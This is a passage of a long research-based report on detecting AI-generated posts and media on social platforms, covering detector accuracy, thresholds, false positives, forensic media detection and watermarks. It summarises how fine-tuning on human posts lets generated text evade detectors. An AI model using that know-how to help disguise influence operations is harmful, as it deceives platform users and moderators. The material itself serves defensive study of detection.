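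The researchers' analysis of style helps to explain the drop. Standard GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do, with far more emojis and fewer mentions of other users. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, fine-tuning reduced the difference in emoji use from 0.92 to 0.05 and the difference in length from 0.60 to 0.08. That left little evidence for detectors that relied on a chatbot's typical style.

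Most of the fine-tuned models were easier to detect than GPT-4o. Under ideal conditions, the RoBERTa classifier's accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 85.7% across the eight versions. No off-the-shelf detector exceeded 61% accuracy on any version.

### Why a similar model was a poor substitute

A platform will rarely have an operator's private model, but it might fine-tune one of its own. Dawkins and colleagues tested this under generous assumptions. They fine-tuned each standard model twice, on a smaller and a larger set of tweets from the same source, and checked whether one version could help detect the other's output.

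For one Llama model, a classifier was 86.4% accurate when trained on text from the version that generated the posts, 78.2% when trained on text from a near-twin, and 56.1% when trained on text from the standard model, which had no fine-tuning. Fast-DetectGPT was even more sensitive, with an AUC of 0.815 using the generating model's probabilities, 0.690 using the near-twin's and 0.720 using the standard model's. The near-twin was therefore a worse substitute than the standard model for this detector.

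The likely reason is that fine-tuning removes the large differences from human writing that chatbots share and leaves small ones peculiar to each version. A classifier trained on one version learns some clues that another doesn't produce. Fast-DetectGPT depends even more on using the same version, since it compares the chosen words with the exact probabilities that produced them, and each round of fine-tuning shifts those probabilities in slightly different directions.

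Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection with these methods is not feasible if the operator's exact model is private. That is fair for Fast-DetectGPT, but perhaps too strong for the classifiers, since 78% is well above guessing. With fine-tuned GPT-4o, the near-twin lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 2.5 points, although that accuracy was already low. A platform that has already removed a network could train on its posts and gain a weak but useful signal against the same operator, though the signal would probably fade when the operator changed models.

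### A study in which fine-tuning mattered less

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* seems at first to contradict these results. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained a classifier based on BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, to separate these replies from human ones. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was at least 85% accurate for every model and platform.

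The researchers then gave the models more help in stages. Adding examples of the user's own replies cut the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6%, and adding related posts by the same user cut it by a further 2 to 10%. Fine-tuning, the last stage, had mixed effects and made some models' replies easier to detect. Overall, Pagan and colleagues put the classifier's accuracy at 70–80% and concluded that AI text remains clearly distinguishable.

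Several differences between the studies account for most of the disagreement:

- **The starting point.** Dawkins and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with standard ones that had seen no human examples. Pagan and colleagues measured what fine-tuning added once the examples and related posts were already in place, so there was less left for it to teach.
- **The models.** All the models that Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned were chat assistants, with an assistant's style to lose. Pagan and colleagues included several raw models that had never had assistant training. These were already harder to detect, and fine-tuning was more likely to backfire on them. It generally helped the assistants more.
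- **The task and the data.** It may be harder to imitate a particular person's reply in a conversation than to write a plausible tweet on a given topic. Pagan and colleagues also drew their human messages at random instead of matching them to the same conversations, so the classifier may have picked up differences in subject.
- **The detector.** Pagan and colleagues always trained their classifier on replies from the models they were testing, which corresponds to the ideal conditions in the other study. They did not test GPTZero or any other off-the-shelf product.

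The two studies largely agree. A classifier given examples from the model that wrote the posts was about 70 to 80% accurate in one and 72 to 86% in the other. Accuracy fell to 50% when the detector had no such examples, as is usual when a platform faces a new operation.

Even figures measured under ideal conditions may overstate how well a classifier recognises machine writing. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) took the facts from 3,000 short human posts about nine disasters and used a fine-tuned Qwen model to write new posts from them. Fourteen off-the-shelf set-ups, including Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and language models asked to judge the posts directly, had AUCs between 0.402 and 0.517, where 0.5 is chance. At a setting meant to keep false positives low, the best of them caught 3.6% of the generated posts.

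Training on other disasters raised the AUC of an existing social media detector to 0.817. But when Zhou and Zhan compared the original human posts with the factual generated ones, a crude classifier scored 0.784 using seven surface features, such as retweet markers, hashtags, links and length. A trained detector scored 0.733 on the same comparison and 0.594 after the researchers evened out those features, so much of its apparent accuracy had come from the format of the posts. Anyone evaluating a detector for a platform should run the same check, because an operator can format posts differently from those in the training set.

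### Tests with current models

These studies used models that are now old. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and Pagan and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Even Janga and Zhan, who published in November 2026, generated their text with two small models from 2024.

Newer tests found high accuracy on longer text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the detector Pangram 4.1 with leading chatbots, which they asked who had written a document. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of fully generated texts. Out of 9,687 human documents in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. On 200 recent stories, including some by the current models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the detectors' accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. One of the researchers works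 for Pangram, though the paper mainly claims that general chatbots now match its detector.

The documents averaged 751 words, however, about forty times the length of a typical tweet in MultiSocial. Checking 1,000 of them cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram at list prices, so a large platform would probably check only posts that already looked suspicious. Sending posts to a model like Claude Fable 5.2 for checking also raises a privacy concern, because such a model can unmask pseudonymous writers. In the same study, it identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

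There is less evidence on how well commercial detectors work on recent social media text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 texts generated by recently released models, including Reddit posts, news articles, research abstracts and Wikipedia pages. Both detectors identified every generated text and flagged none of the 200 human texts. Samples of that size could still miss a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. The larger limitation is that the study used the models as supplied. GPTZero had also done well against standard GPT-4o before fine-tuning defeated it.

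Detection products also differ in performance. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first with an overall score of 0.982, followed by GPTZero with 0.909. The order stayed the same when the researchers controlled for length. GPTZero's failure on fine-tuned posts in 2025 therefore doesn't prove that the current version of Pangram would also fail on them.

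None of these tests ran a commercial detector on tweet-length posts from a current model fine-tuned on social media, and older results don't settle how well a detector would do. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that posts from a model with 235 billion parameters were harder to detect than those from one with 8 billion. The AUC of the MultiSocial classifier fell from 0.812 on the smaller model's posts to 0.596 on the larger one's, whereas the AUC of a classifier trained on both models' posts fell by less than 0.02. Pagan and colleagues did not find that larger models were harder to detect. Detection has also improved. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues measured 55% accuracy for GPT-4o in judging who wrote the prose, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

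## Setting a detection threshold and judging whole accounts

A detector gives each post a score, and the platform has to choose a threshold for flagging posts. A lower threshold catches more generated posts but also flags more human ones. How much those false positives matter depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all posts that are generated.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a platform checks a million posts with a detector that has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 2% of the posts are generated, the detector flags 14,000 generated posts and 9,800 human ones, so 59% of its flags are right. If only 0.1% are generated, it flags 700 generated posts and 9,990 human ones, and under 7% of its flags are right. In general,

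share of flags that are right = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the base rate, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate.

When generated posts are rare, catching more of them hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 9% of flags would be correct even if the detector caught every generated post. For 90% of flags to be correct at the original 70% detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one human post in 13,000.

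Few tests are large enough to confirm such a low rate. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human documents in Desai and colleagues' test, but a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.03% could produce the same result by chance. At that rate, three flags in ten would still be wrong in this example. The chatbots in the same study flagged 0.5–5% of the news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram judged human, although nobody could verify who had written them.

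A platform can improve these odds by running the same detector only on suspicious accounts. If 20% of those accounts' posts are generated, 95% of the flags will be right. A high base rate is less helpful when honest users are the ones posting generated text. On a site where 40% of posts are generated, 98% of flags would be right, but most of the flagged posts would be from people who had used a chatbot to write about their jobs.

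The platform also has to estimate the base rate, and the share of posts flagged is a poor guide to it. In the example, a twentyfold rise in generated posts only takes that share from 1.07% to 2.38%. If *q* is the share flagged, a better estimate is

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrects for both false positives and false negatives, using web pages from before 2022 to check how often its detectors flag human text. Estimated totals can be useful even when individual flags are unreliable. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) applies Pangram to US campaigns' websites, emails and X posts, and treats the results as estimates subject to error.

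### False positives in political comments

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, measured false positives on social media without knowing who wrote each comment. Almost nobody could have generated a social media post before the language model GPT-2 appeared in 2019, so nearly every older post that a detector flags as AI-generated is a false positive. The comments they used were from 2019, so a few may have been generated, but far too few to affect the results.

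The comments came from political and Black communities on Reddit and from the YouTube channels of CNN, MSNBC and Fox News. The researchers mostly used comments of more than 50 tokens, because the detectors were even less reliable on shorter ones. They had set two detectors, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster, to a false positive rate of 1% on the original test data, but these flagged 9–21% of comments in the main 2019 sets. Another detector, RADAR, which they used as supplied, flagged 40–73%.

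The Reddit results also differed by community:

| Detector | Democrats | Republicans | BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 21.4% |
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 72.9% |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal comments slightly more often than conservative ones. RAIDAR and RADAR clearly did so on Reddit, but Binoculars showed almost no difference and Ghostbuster tended to flag conservative comments more often. On YouTube, RAIDAR flagged 16.9% of comments from MSNBC's channel, 14.8% from Fox's and 13.9% from CNN's, with overlapping margins of error. The evidence is therefore stronger for bias in particular detectors than for a general bias against liberals. Even so, a platform that used RAIDAR to reduce the reach of flagged posts would have wrongly demoted Democrats' comments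 about 60% more often than Republicans'.

Several detectors flagged comments about LGBTQ+ people more often than general YouTube comments. Ghostbuster flagged 27–30% of the LGBTQ+ comments from 2019, compared with 17–21% of the general ones, although the LGBTQ+ sample was small.

The old comments also provide a baseline for the newer results. Ghostbuster flagged 17.3% of CNN comments from 2019 and 17.6% of those from 2024, so the 2024 figure does not show that AI wrote about one in six of that year's comments.

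The researchers tried to reduce the errors by labeling old comments that RAIDAR had wrongly flagged with high confidence as human and retraining it on them. The false positive rate fell from 14.8% to 9.3% on Fox comments, but only from 16.9% to 15.3% on MSNBC comments.

The audit covered only English and no commercial detectors, so Pangram or GPTZero might have done much better. Any platform with an archive can run the same test on its old posts, separately for each language and community. But a test on old posts cannot measure how a detector handles posts by people who now use AI to tidy their writing.

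### Capping false positives first

A common way to choose a threshold is to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This treats a one-percentage-point rise in either error rate as equally bad, which makes little sense when human posts outnumber generated ones by a thousand to one.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest that a platform first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. It then adjusts each detector's threshold on the kind of content the platform handles until the detector meets the cap, and compares how much generated text each detector misses. Raw scores can't be compared directly because products use different scales and the best threshold varies even within one product. For Pangram, the threshold that maximised the difference between the true and false positive rates was 0.002 on restaurant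 reviews and 1.0 on novels.

Jabarian and Imas tested this on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from each of four AI models, all from 2025 or earlier. The ranges below show the share of generated passages that each detector missed, depending on the model:

| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
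| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa, an older open detector | Over 99% | Over 99% |

GPTZero's result changes so sharply because its scores cluster near the extremes. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold tested between 0.1 and 0.9, so it could meet the stricter cap only by flagging nothing. A detector can have a high AUC and still catch nothing under a strict cap. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2025) therefore recommends reporting the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors tested in the paper caught as little as 0% of generated text in some settings.

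The sample was too small to test very strict caps on false positives. When Jabarian and Imas set a cap of 0.01%, Pangram still flagged about one human passage, or 0.05% of the total. Passages under 50 words were also harder to classify, and at the thresholds the researchers used for them, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews and 1.9% of Amazon reviews. The researchers expect results to change as models and detectors change, and they call for routine public audits, similar to banks' stress tests, so that platforms can reset their thresholds.

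### Pooling an account's posts

A moderator usually has to judge an account rather than one post, and several weak results can add up to a strong one. Suppose a detector catches only 30% of an operator's short posts and wrongly flags 1% of human posts. The platform checks 20 posts from each account and flags the account if at least three score positive. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging an account is

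Σ*ₖ*₌₃²⁰ C(20, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻*ᵏ*

where *p* is the chance of a flag on each post and C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* posts from 20. The number of flags required makes a large difference:

| Positive posts required | Honest accounts flagged | Accounts with only generated posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 0.004% | 89.3% |

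If 0.1% of accounts post generated text, about half the accounts flagged under the three-post rule actually do. If the platform judged each account by a single post, only 3% of flagged accounts would. The limit must also depend on how many posts the platform checks. An honest user with 1,000 posts would have about ten false flags, so a fixed limit of three would flag nearly every long-standing user.

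Pooling also works well in tests on real accounts. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each account's messages instead of counting flags. On the AI-run Twitter accounts, their best account-level classifier had an AUC of 0.72 for single messages, about 0.97 for 20 messages per account and 0.99 for all available messages. Weaker detectors gained less, with Binoculars rising only from 0.55 to 0.69. These accounts had revealed that they were AI-run, so a platform should expect smaller gains against a careful operator.

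### Is reliable detection possible in principle?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on the accuracy of any detector. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and generated text. Take any set of possible texts and compare the chance that a human's text falls in it with the chance that a model's does. TV is the largest difference for any set:

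TV = max*_E* |P_human(*E*) − P_AI(*E*)|

It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Applying this limit at every false positive rate gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUC of only about 0.6. The detector in the million-post example, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%, requires a TV of at least 0.69.

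Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people. They found that larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human web text, but their method sorted the vocabulary into only five groups, which could hide many differences. More recent results suggest that TV remains large for ordinary chatbot prose. Pangram's 97% detection rate with almost no false positives implies a TV of about 0.97 on the long documents that Desai and colleagues tested. TV may be much smaller for short posts by fine-tuned models, which Dawkins and colleagues found far harder to detect.

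Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but point out that it applies to a single sample. Someone investigating a Twitter account can collect many. For *n* independent samples, the total variation distance between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast:

TV*ₙ* ≈ 1 − exp(−*nI*)

Here *I*, the Chernoff information, measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. It is above zero whenever they differ at all, so enough samples will always separate them. To reach an AUC of *ε* when the single-sample distance is *δ*, the best detector needs a number of samples on the order of

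(1/*δ*²) log(1/(1 − *ε*))

As with the length of a single post, halving the distance quadruples the amount needed. Even a second sample can help a lot. In one of the researchers' experiments, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two independent passages instead of one.

### When posts do not give independent evidence

Posts by the same person are rarely independent, because people repeat their vocabulary, sentence patterns and subjects. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to related samples and found that a detector needs more samples when they are related. However, their theory compares a model's writing with human writing in general, while an account contains one person's writing. If the detector mistakes that person's usual style for a machine's, more posts will only make the mistake look more certain.

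For instance, suppose the 1% false positive rate comes entirely from 2% of honest users, whose writing style triggers the detector on half their posts. Nearly all of them will have at least three flags in 20 posts, so the rule will wrongly flag 2% of honest accounts instead of 0.1%. If one account in a thousand is generated, fewer than 5% of flagged accounts will be generated. The differences between communities in the Reddit audit suggest a real risk that false positives cluster in this way.

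People who use AI to edit their own words create a similar problem. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that after a model made extremely minor edits to human text, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of samples, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Under the three-post rule, someone who edited every post this way would be at least as likely to be flagged as an operator whose posts the detector catches 30% of the time. The newer Pangram 4.1 labels text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain level, so it may treat such users more fairly.

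### What a score can justify

A high score across many posts is a good reason to have a person review an account. Trokhymovych and colleagues say platforms should not use the researchers' models to ban accounts automatically and should involve human reviewers before any punishment.

Rereading the posts may not help the reviewer much. In *Who Said That?* (2023), people correctly classified 96.5% of answers from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, but the judges in Dawkins and colleagues' later study did little better than chance on tweets from a fine-tuned model. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence outside the text, such as sign-up records, posting times and links to other accounts.

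The platform can also ask for evidence that a person runs the account. This takes an honest user little time and lets them correct a mistaken flag, but passing the check does not prove that they wrote the posts or were honest about their identity.

Reducing the account's reach is riskier because the user may never notice. It can be reasonable as a temporary step during a review if the platform tells the user, allows an appeal and checks whether some communities lose reach more often than others.

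Even a correct detector score should not lead to removal on its own, because it is not evidence of a false identity or secret coordination.

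## Detecting generated images, audio and video

Forensic detectors measure the traces that generators leave in images, audio and video, including some too faint for a person to notice. Uploading, cropping or re-filming a file can erase these traces, so a detector that works in the laboratory may fail on the copy that reaches a moderator.

### What forensic detectors measure

Most image and video generators start from random noise, remove it in steps and enlarge the result, which leaves faint patterns in the pixels. Many detectors look for these patterns in a picture's fine detail, which they can separate from the coarse detail. Other detectors pass each picture or video frame through a large existing image model, which converts it into a list of numbers describing its content and style. A small classifier then uses those numbers to label the image as real or generated.

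In video, a detector can also compare frames, since generated objects may change shape or move implausibly. One such detector, D3, measures how much the change from frame to frame varies. Newer detectors often use a vision-language model, a chatbot-like system that accepts images, to judge whether a scene makes sense. If someone is speaking on camera, a detector can compare the sound with the speaker's lips, which should close for "m", "b" and "p".

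Early detectors of generated speech used hand-designed measures of frequency, wave timing and intonation, according to *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025). Most newer ones are neural networks trained on recordings. They tend to rely on traces left by the vocoder, the component that turns a speech model's output into sound waves, so they do much worse on speech produced in an unfamiliar way.

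Like text classifiers, most of these detectors are trained on labelled examples and can learn accidental differences between the real and generated sets. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that real and generated clips in some video collections have different frame rates or compression formats.

### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Detectors can become less accurate when new generators leave different traces. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), by Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, describes a detector with an AUC above 0.998 on current deepfakes (generated or altered media that show people doing or saying things they never did). The detector's true positive rate fell by more than 30% on deepfakes made with techniques only six months newer. In *DF26* (2026), two detectors that compare frames had AUCs of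 0.943 and 0.923 on an established collection, but only 0.498 and 0.631 on videos from recent generators.

Compression does separate damage. Platforms shrink files on upload, mostly by discarding fine detail, and people often download a video from one platform and post it on another. Liu and colleagues simulated this by compressing videos repeatedly with settings measured on six platforms, including X, TikTok and WhatsApp. Testing the same videos before and after let them separate the effect of compression from the effect of new generators and subjects. These are the approximate AUCs for three detectors:

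| Detector and main evidence | Older test collection | New videos before compression | After five or more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep, fine detail | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| Skyra-RL, vision-language model | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| D3, changes between frames | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The detector WaveRep worked well on videos from new generators, but on compressed videos it did no better than chance. Neither new generators nor compression affected D3, but it was never accurate enough to be much use. On the full set of 10,000 videos, none of the 18 detectors caught more than 15% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. The test included only detectors with publicly released code, so commercial products may do better.

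Compression also hurt detectors trained specifically on generated video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine generators to continue real footage of wars, disasters and other crises from its first frame. Five such detector set-ups caught an average of 46.0% of the generated videos before simulated sharing on social media and 1.4% afterwards.

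Screenshots and re-filming replace the original pixels. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) sent 20,000 images through messaging and social platforms two to six times each, and separately re-photographed them from screens and other displays. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) later tested detectors on this collection, and some specialised ones caught fewer than 1% of the fakes. The best approach, a simple classifier on top of a large general image model, was about 72% accurate.

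Partial edits are hard to detect because most of the picture is real. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) reports good results when the altered area covered more than half the image and poor ones when it covered less than a fifth. A detector may also flag an edited image correctly without finding the edit. According to *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), many detectors respond to a faint trace that editing models leave across the whole picture, and they fail when it is missing. In a test for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), most detectors judged that an altered photograph of an arrested woman, posted by the White House, was real.

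Detectors can also mistake real videos for generated ones. A phone that keeps refocusing or films in poor light produces flicker and grain that resemble a generator's mistakes. D3's false positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on real videos with such effects than on other real videos. At their own thresholds, the published detectors tested in *CivicBench* (2026) flagged 10.6% to 37.0% of real political clips as generated.

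*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites earlier research in which speech detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard laboratory test did no better than guessing on recordings from outside that test. Scores have since improved. In October 2026, thirteen systems passed 95% on a leaderboard cited in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting the winner. A platform would still need to test these systems on the compressed, noisy clips its users post.

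### Results on media that people actually shared

Simulations can only approximate what happens to a file online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), an early test on real cases, found that open-source detectors had AUCs 45–50% lower than on older test collections.

A larger and more recent test uses Community Notes, X's system for letting volunteers add corrections to posts. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they classified as AI-generated, mainly from the notes. For comparison, they took an equal number of real images that people had posted with misleading captions, matched by year. They then ran three specialised detectors and three general AI models without further training:

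| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| BFree | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

Some of the labels are wrong. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with about 91% of the labels, so even a perfect detector might have scored only a little over 90%. Gemma 3 also helped assign the labels, with access to the volunteers' notes, which may have inflated its score. The general models are older than today's best, and newer ones may have improved on images as they have on text.

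These problems affect the trend over time less. RINE detected 74.7% of the generated images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025, while false positive rates stayed fairly steady for all six systems. A platform that judged its detector by complaints from wrongly flagged users would therefore have missed the decline.

Commercial detectors can do much better on still images. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents on social media. Outside fact-checkers or news organisations had verified nearly all of these as real or fake. Reality Defender was 93.5% accurate on images and missed 5.5% of the fakes. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 4 of the 32 real images, but 32 is too small a sample to give a reliable false positive rate.

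Lin and colleagues tested three commercial products on video, and none beat the 81.5% accuracy of calling every clip fake. Hive Moderation missed 66% of the fake videos at its usual threshold. Its AUC of 0.780 suggests that a better threshold would have helped, but a platform needs its own labelled examples to find one.

One platform deals with unreliable flags by combining the results for each creator. According to *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026), it checks posts once they pass 500 views, then shows posts from some creators who post a lot of generated content to fewer new and occasional users. The platform reported that views among occasional users rose by 0.21%, but this measures engagement and doesn't show whether the system reduced manipulation.

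### Tools that recognise one company's output

A general forensic detector estimates whether any AI model made a file. Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance offer tools that instead check for a watermark or signed record added by the company's own products. Finding one is strong evidence that those products made or edited the file, but its absence is only weak evidence that the file isn't AI-generated, because another company's model may have made it or the mark may have been lost.

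Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required AI companies with at least a million users to provide a public detector for their own content. That month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for such tools from thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. They found tools from six, and only one of these recognised every test image that its own company's generator had made.

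The European Broadcasting Union (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, reviewed several of these tools for journalists. Google's tool failed to detect a Google-made image that had been photographed on a screen. Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped, according to a Reuters analysis that the EBU cites. OpenAI uses Google's watermark, SynthID, but each company's tool detects only that company's output, so a moderator may have to try several. The EBU also tried a demonstration of Nvidia's general video detector, which needs no watermark, and got mixed results.

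Detection tools change quickly. When the EBU reviewed OpenAI's tool, it accepted images and audio but not video, so journalists were submitting screenshots from videos instead. By October, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reported that the tool had found a watermark indicating that OpenAI's products made the video.

Detection tools can also be wrong about what they find. In *'Before Patriot Front' Video Of Woman From Reuters Subway Photo*, Thompson (2026) had to update a fact-check because Google's Gemini chatbot first reported that Google's AI had made or edited a video and later changed its answer. Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini could confuse results for different files within the same chat, so starting a new chat for each file is safer.

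### Real footage dismissed as fake

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. On 12 March he gave a press conference, which the Israeli government broadcast live. Viewers thought they saw six fingers on his hand and concluded that the video was AI-generated. Fact-checkers showed that the extra finger was the edge of his palm, but Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled the footage as AI-generated in replies to users (BOOM, 2026).

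Netanyahu then posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands to show five fingers on each. Doubters said that his coffee should have spilled. NDTV reported that Grok also called this video a deepfake. According to IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* (2026), an X user said it was "78.9% likely" to be AI-generated. A figure like that means little without the detector's name and error rates. PolitiFact (2026) settled the question with ordinary evidence. The café had posted its own pictures of the visit, and its interior matched earlier images.

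People looking for glitches often find them in real footage. Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips to 225 people, who called about a third of the real ones AI-generated. AI specialists were no more accurate than students. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit community devoted to spotting AI mislabeled 55 of 166 real posts as AI-generated.

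Doubt about whether a recording is real can also help the person it shows. Newsday (2025) reported that in September 2025, President Donald Trump said a video of objects being thrown from a White House window had to be AI-generated, hours after the White House press team had seemed to confirm that the video was real. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, told BOOM that realistic AI "creates an instant alibi" against genuine recordings of abuses. A platform that wrongly labels such a recording as AI-generated would make that excuse more believable.

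### Checking a disputed clip

Since a detector can err in both directions, a moderator should start with evidence that doesn't depend on one:

1. Check the provenance, the recorded information about where the file came from. This means looking for a signed record or watermark with the relevant companies' tools, and remembering that a missing mark proves little.

2. Search for earlier copies. In October 2026, a video of a huge wave swamping a ship spread on X. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026) traced copies back to March, and the early ones carried AI labels. An older copy may also be sharper, which gives a detector more to work with.

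3. Establish the context: who filmed the clip, where and when, and whether other recordings show the same event. In Chrysidis and colleagues' collection of misleading posts on X, 60% of the images and 76% of the videos were real media with misleading captions, and only 16% and 13% were AI-generated. A forensic detector could correctly pass every one of those real files and leave the deception untouched.

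4. Run a general detector on the best available copy, preferably one tested on similar files, and compare it with another that uses different evidence. Two detectors that both rely on fine detail may fail together on a compressed clip. For the ship video, Hive Moderation and Sightengine both indicated AI, which supported what the earlier copies had already shown.

5. Send important unresolved cases to a forensic specialist. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, even commercial detectors were less accurate than human forensic analysts. Specialists cannot settle everything either: 36% of the cases analysed by WITNESS's rapid response force produced no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality, according to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*. The moderator should then record the clip as unresolved instead of treating a detector's score as the answer.

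## Marking content at the source: signed metadata and watermarks

A company that runs an AI generator can mark each file when it is generated, so that nobody has to infer its origin later from traces in the pixels. The company can attach a signed record, hide a watermark in the content, or store a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file) in its database.

### How a Content Credential works

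Content Credentials are signed provenance metadata that travel inside the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded, sets the format. Suppose an AI image generator makes a picture of a flooded street. Following C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the company's software creates the record in four steps:

1. It writes a list of assertions, which are statements about the file. They might record that an AI model made the picture, which product it was and when.

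2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it to the list. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel, so it binds the record to this picture. Anyone who copied the record onto another picture would create a mismatch.

3. It combines the hashes of all the assertions into a single claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Other people can check the signature with a matching public key, but they cannot use that key to sign anything.

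4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a unit called a manifest and stores this in the file, with a certificate that links the public key to the signer's name.

When someone edits the picture, software that supports the standard can add a second manifest describing the change, so the file carries its edit history.

C2PA relies on certificate authorities, organisations that vet signers and sign their certificates, because a certificate would prove little if people could issue their own. An authority's own certificate may be signed by a higher authority. The checker follows this chain upwards until it reaches a name on a trust list, much as a web browser does to check that a bank's website is genuine.

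*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how a checker then looks for a manifest, confirms that a signer on the trust list signed it, and recalculates the file's hash to compare with the stored one. If all three checks succeed, a trusted signer made the manifest's statements about this exact file, and nobody has altered either since.

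### What a valid credential leaves open

Signed metadata does not show that the content is true. A camera can sign an accurate record of a staged scene, and a press office can sign a misleading photograph. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

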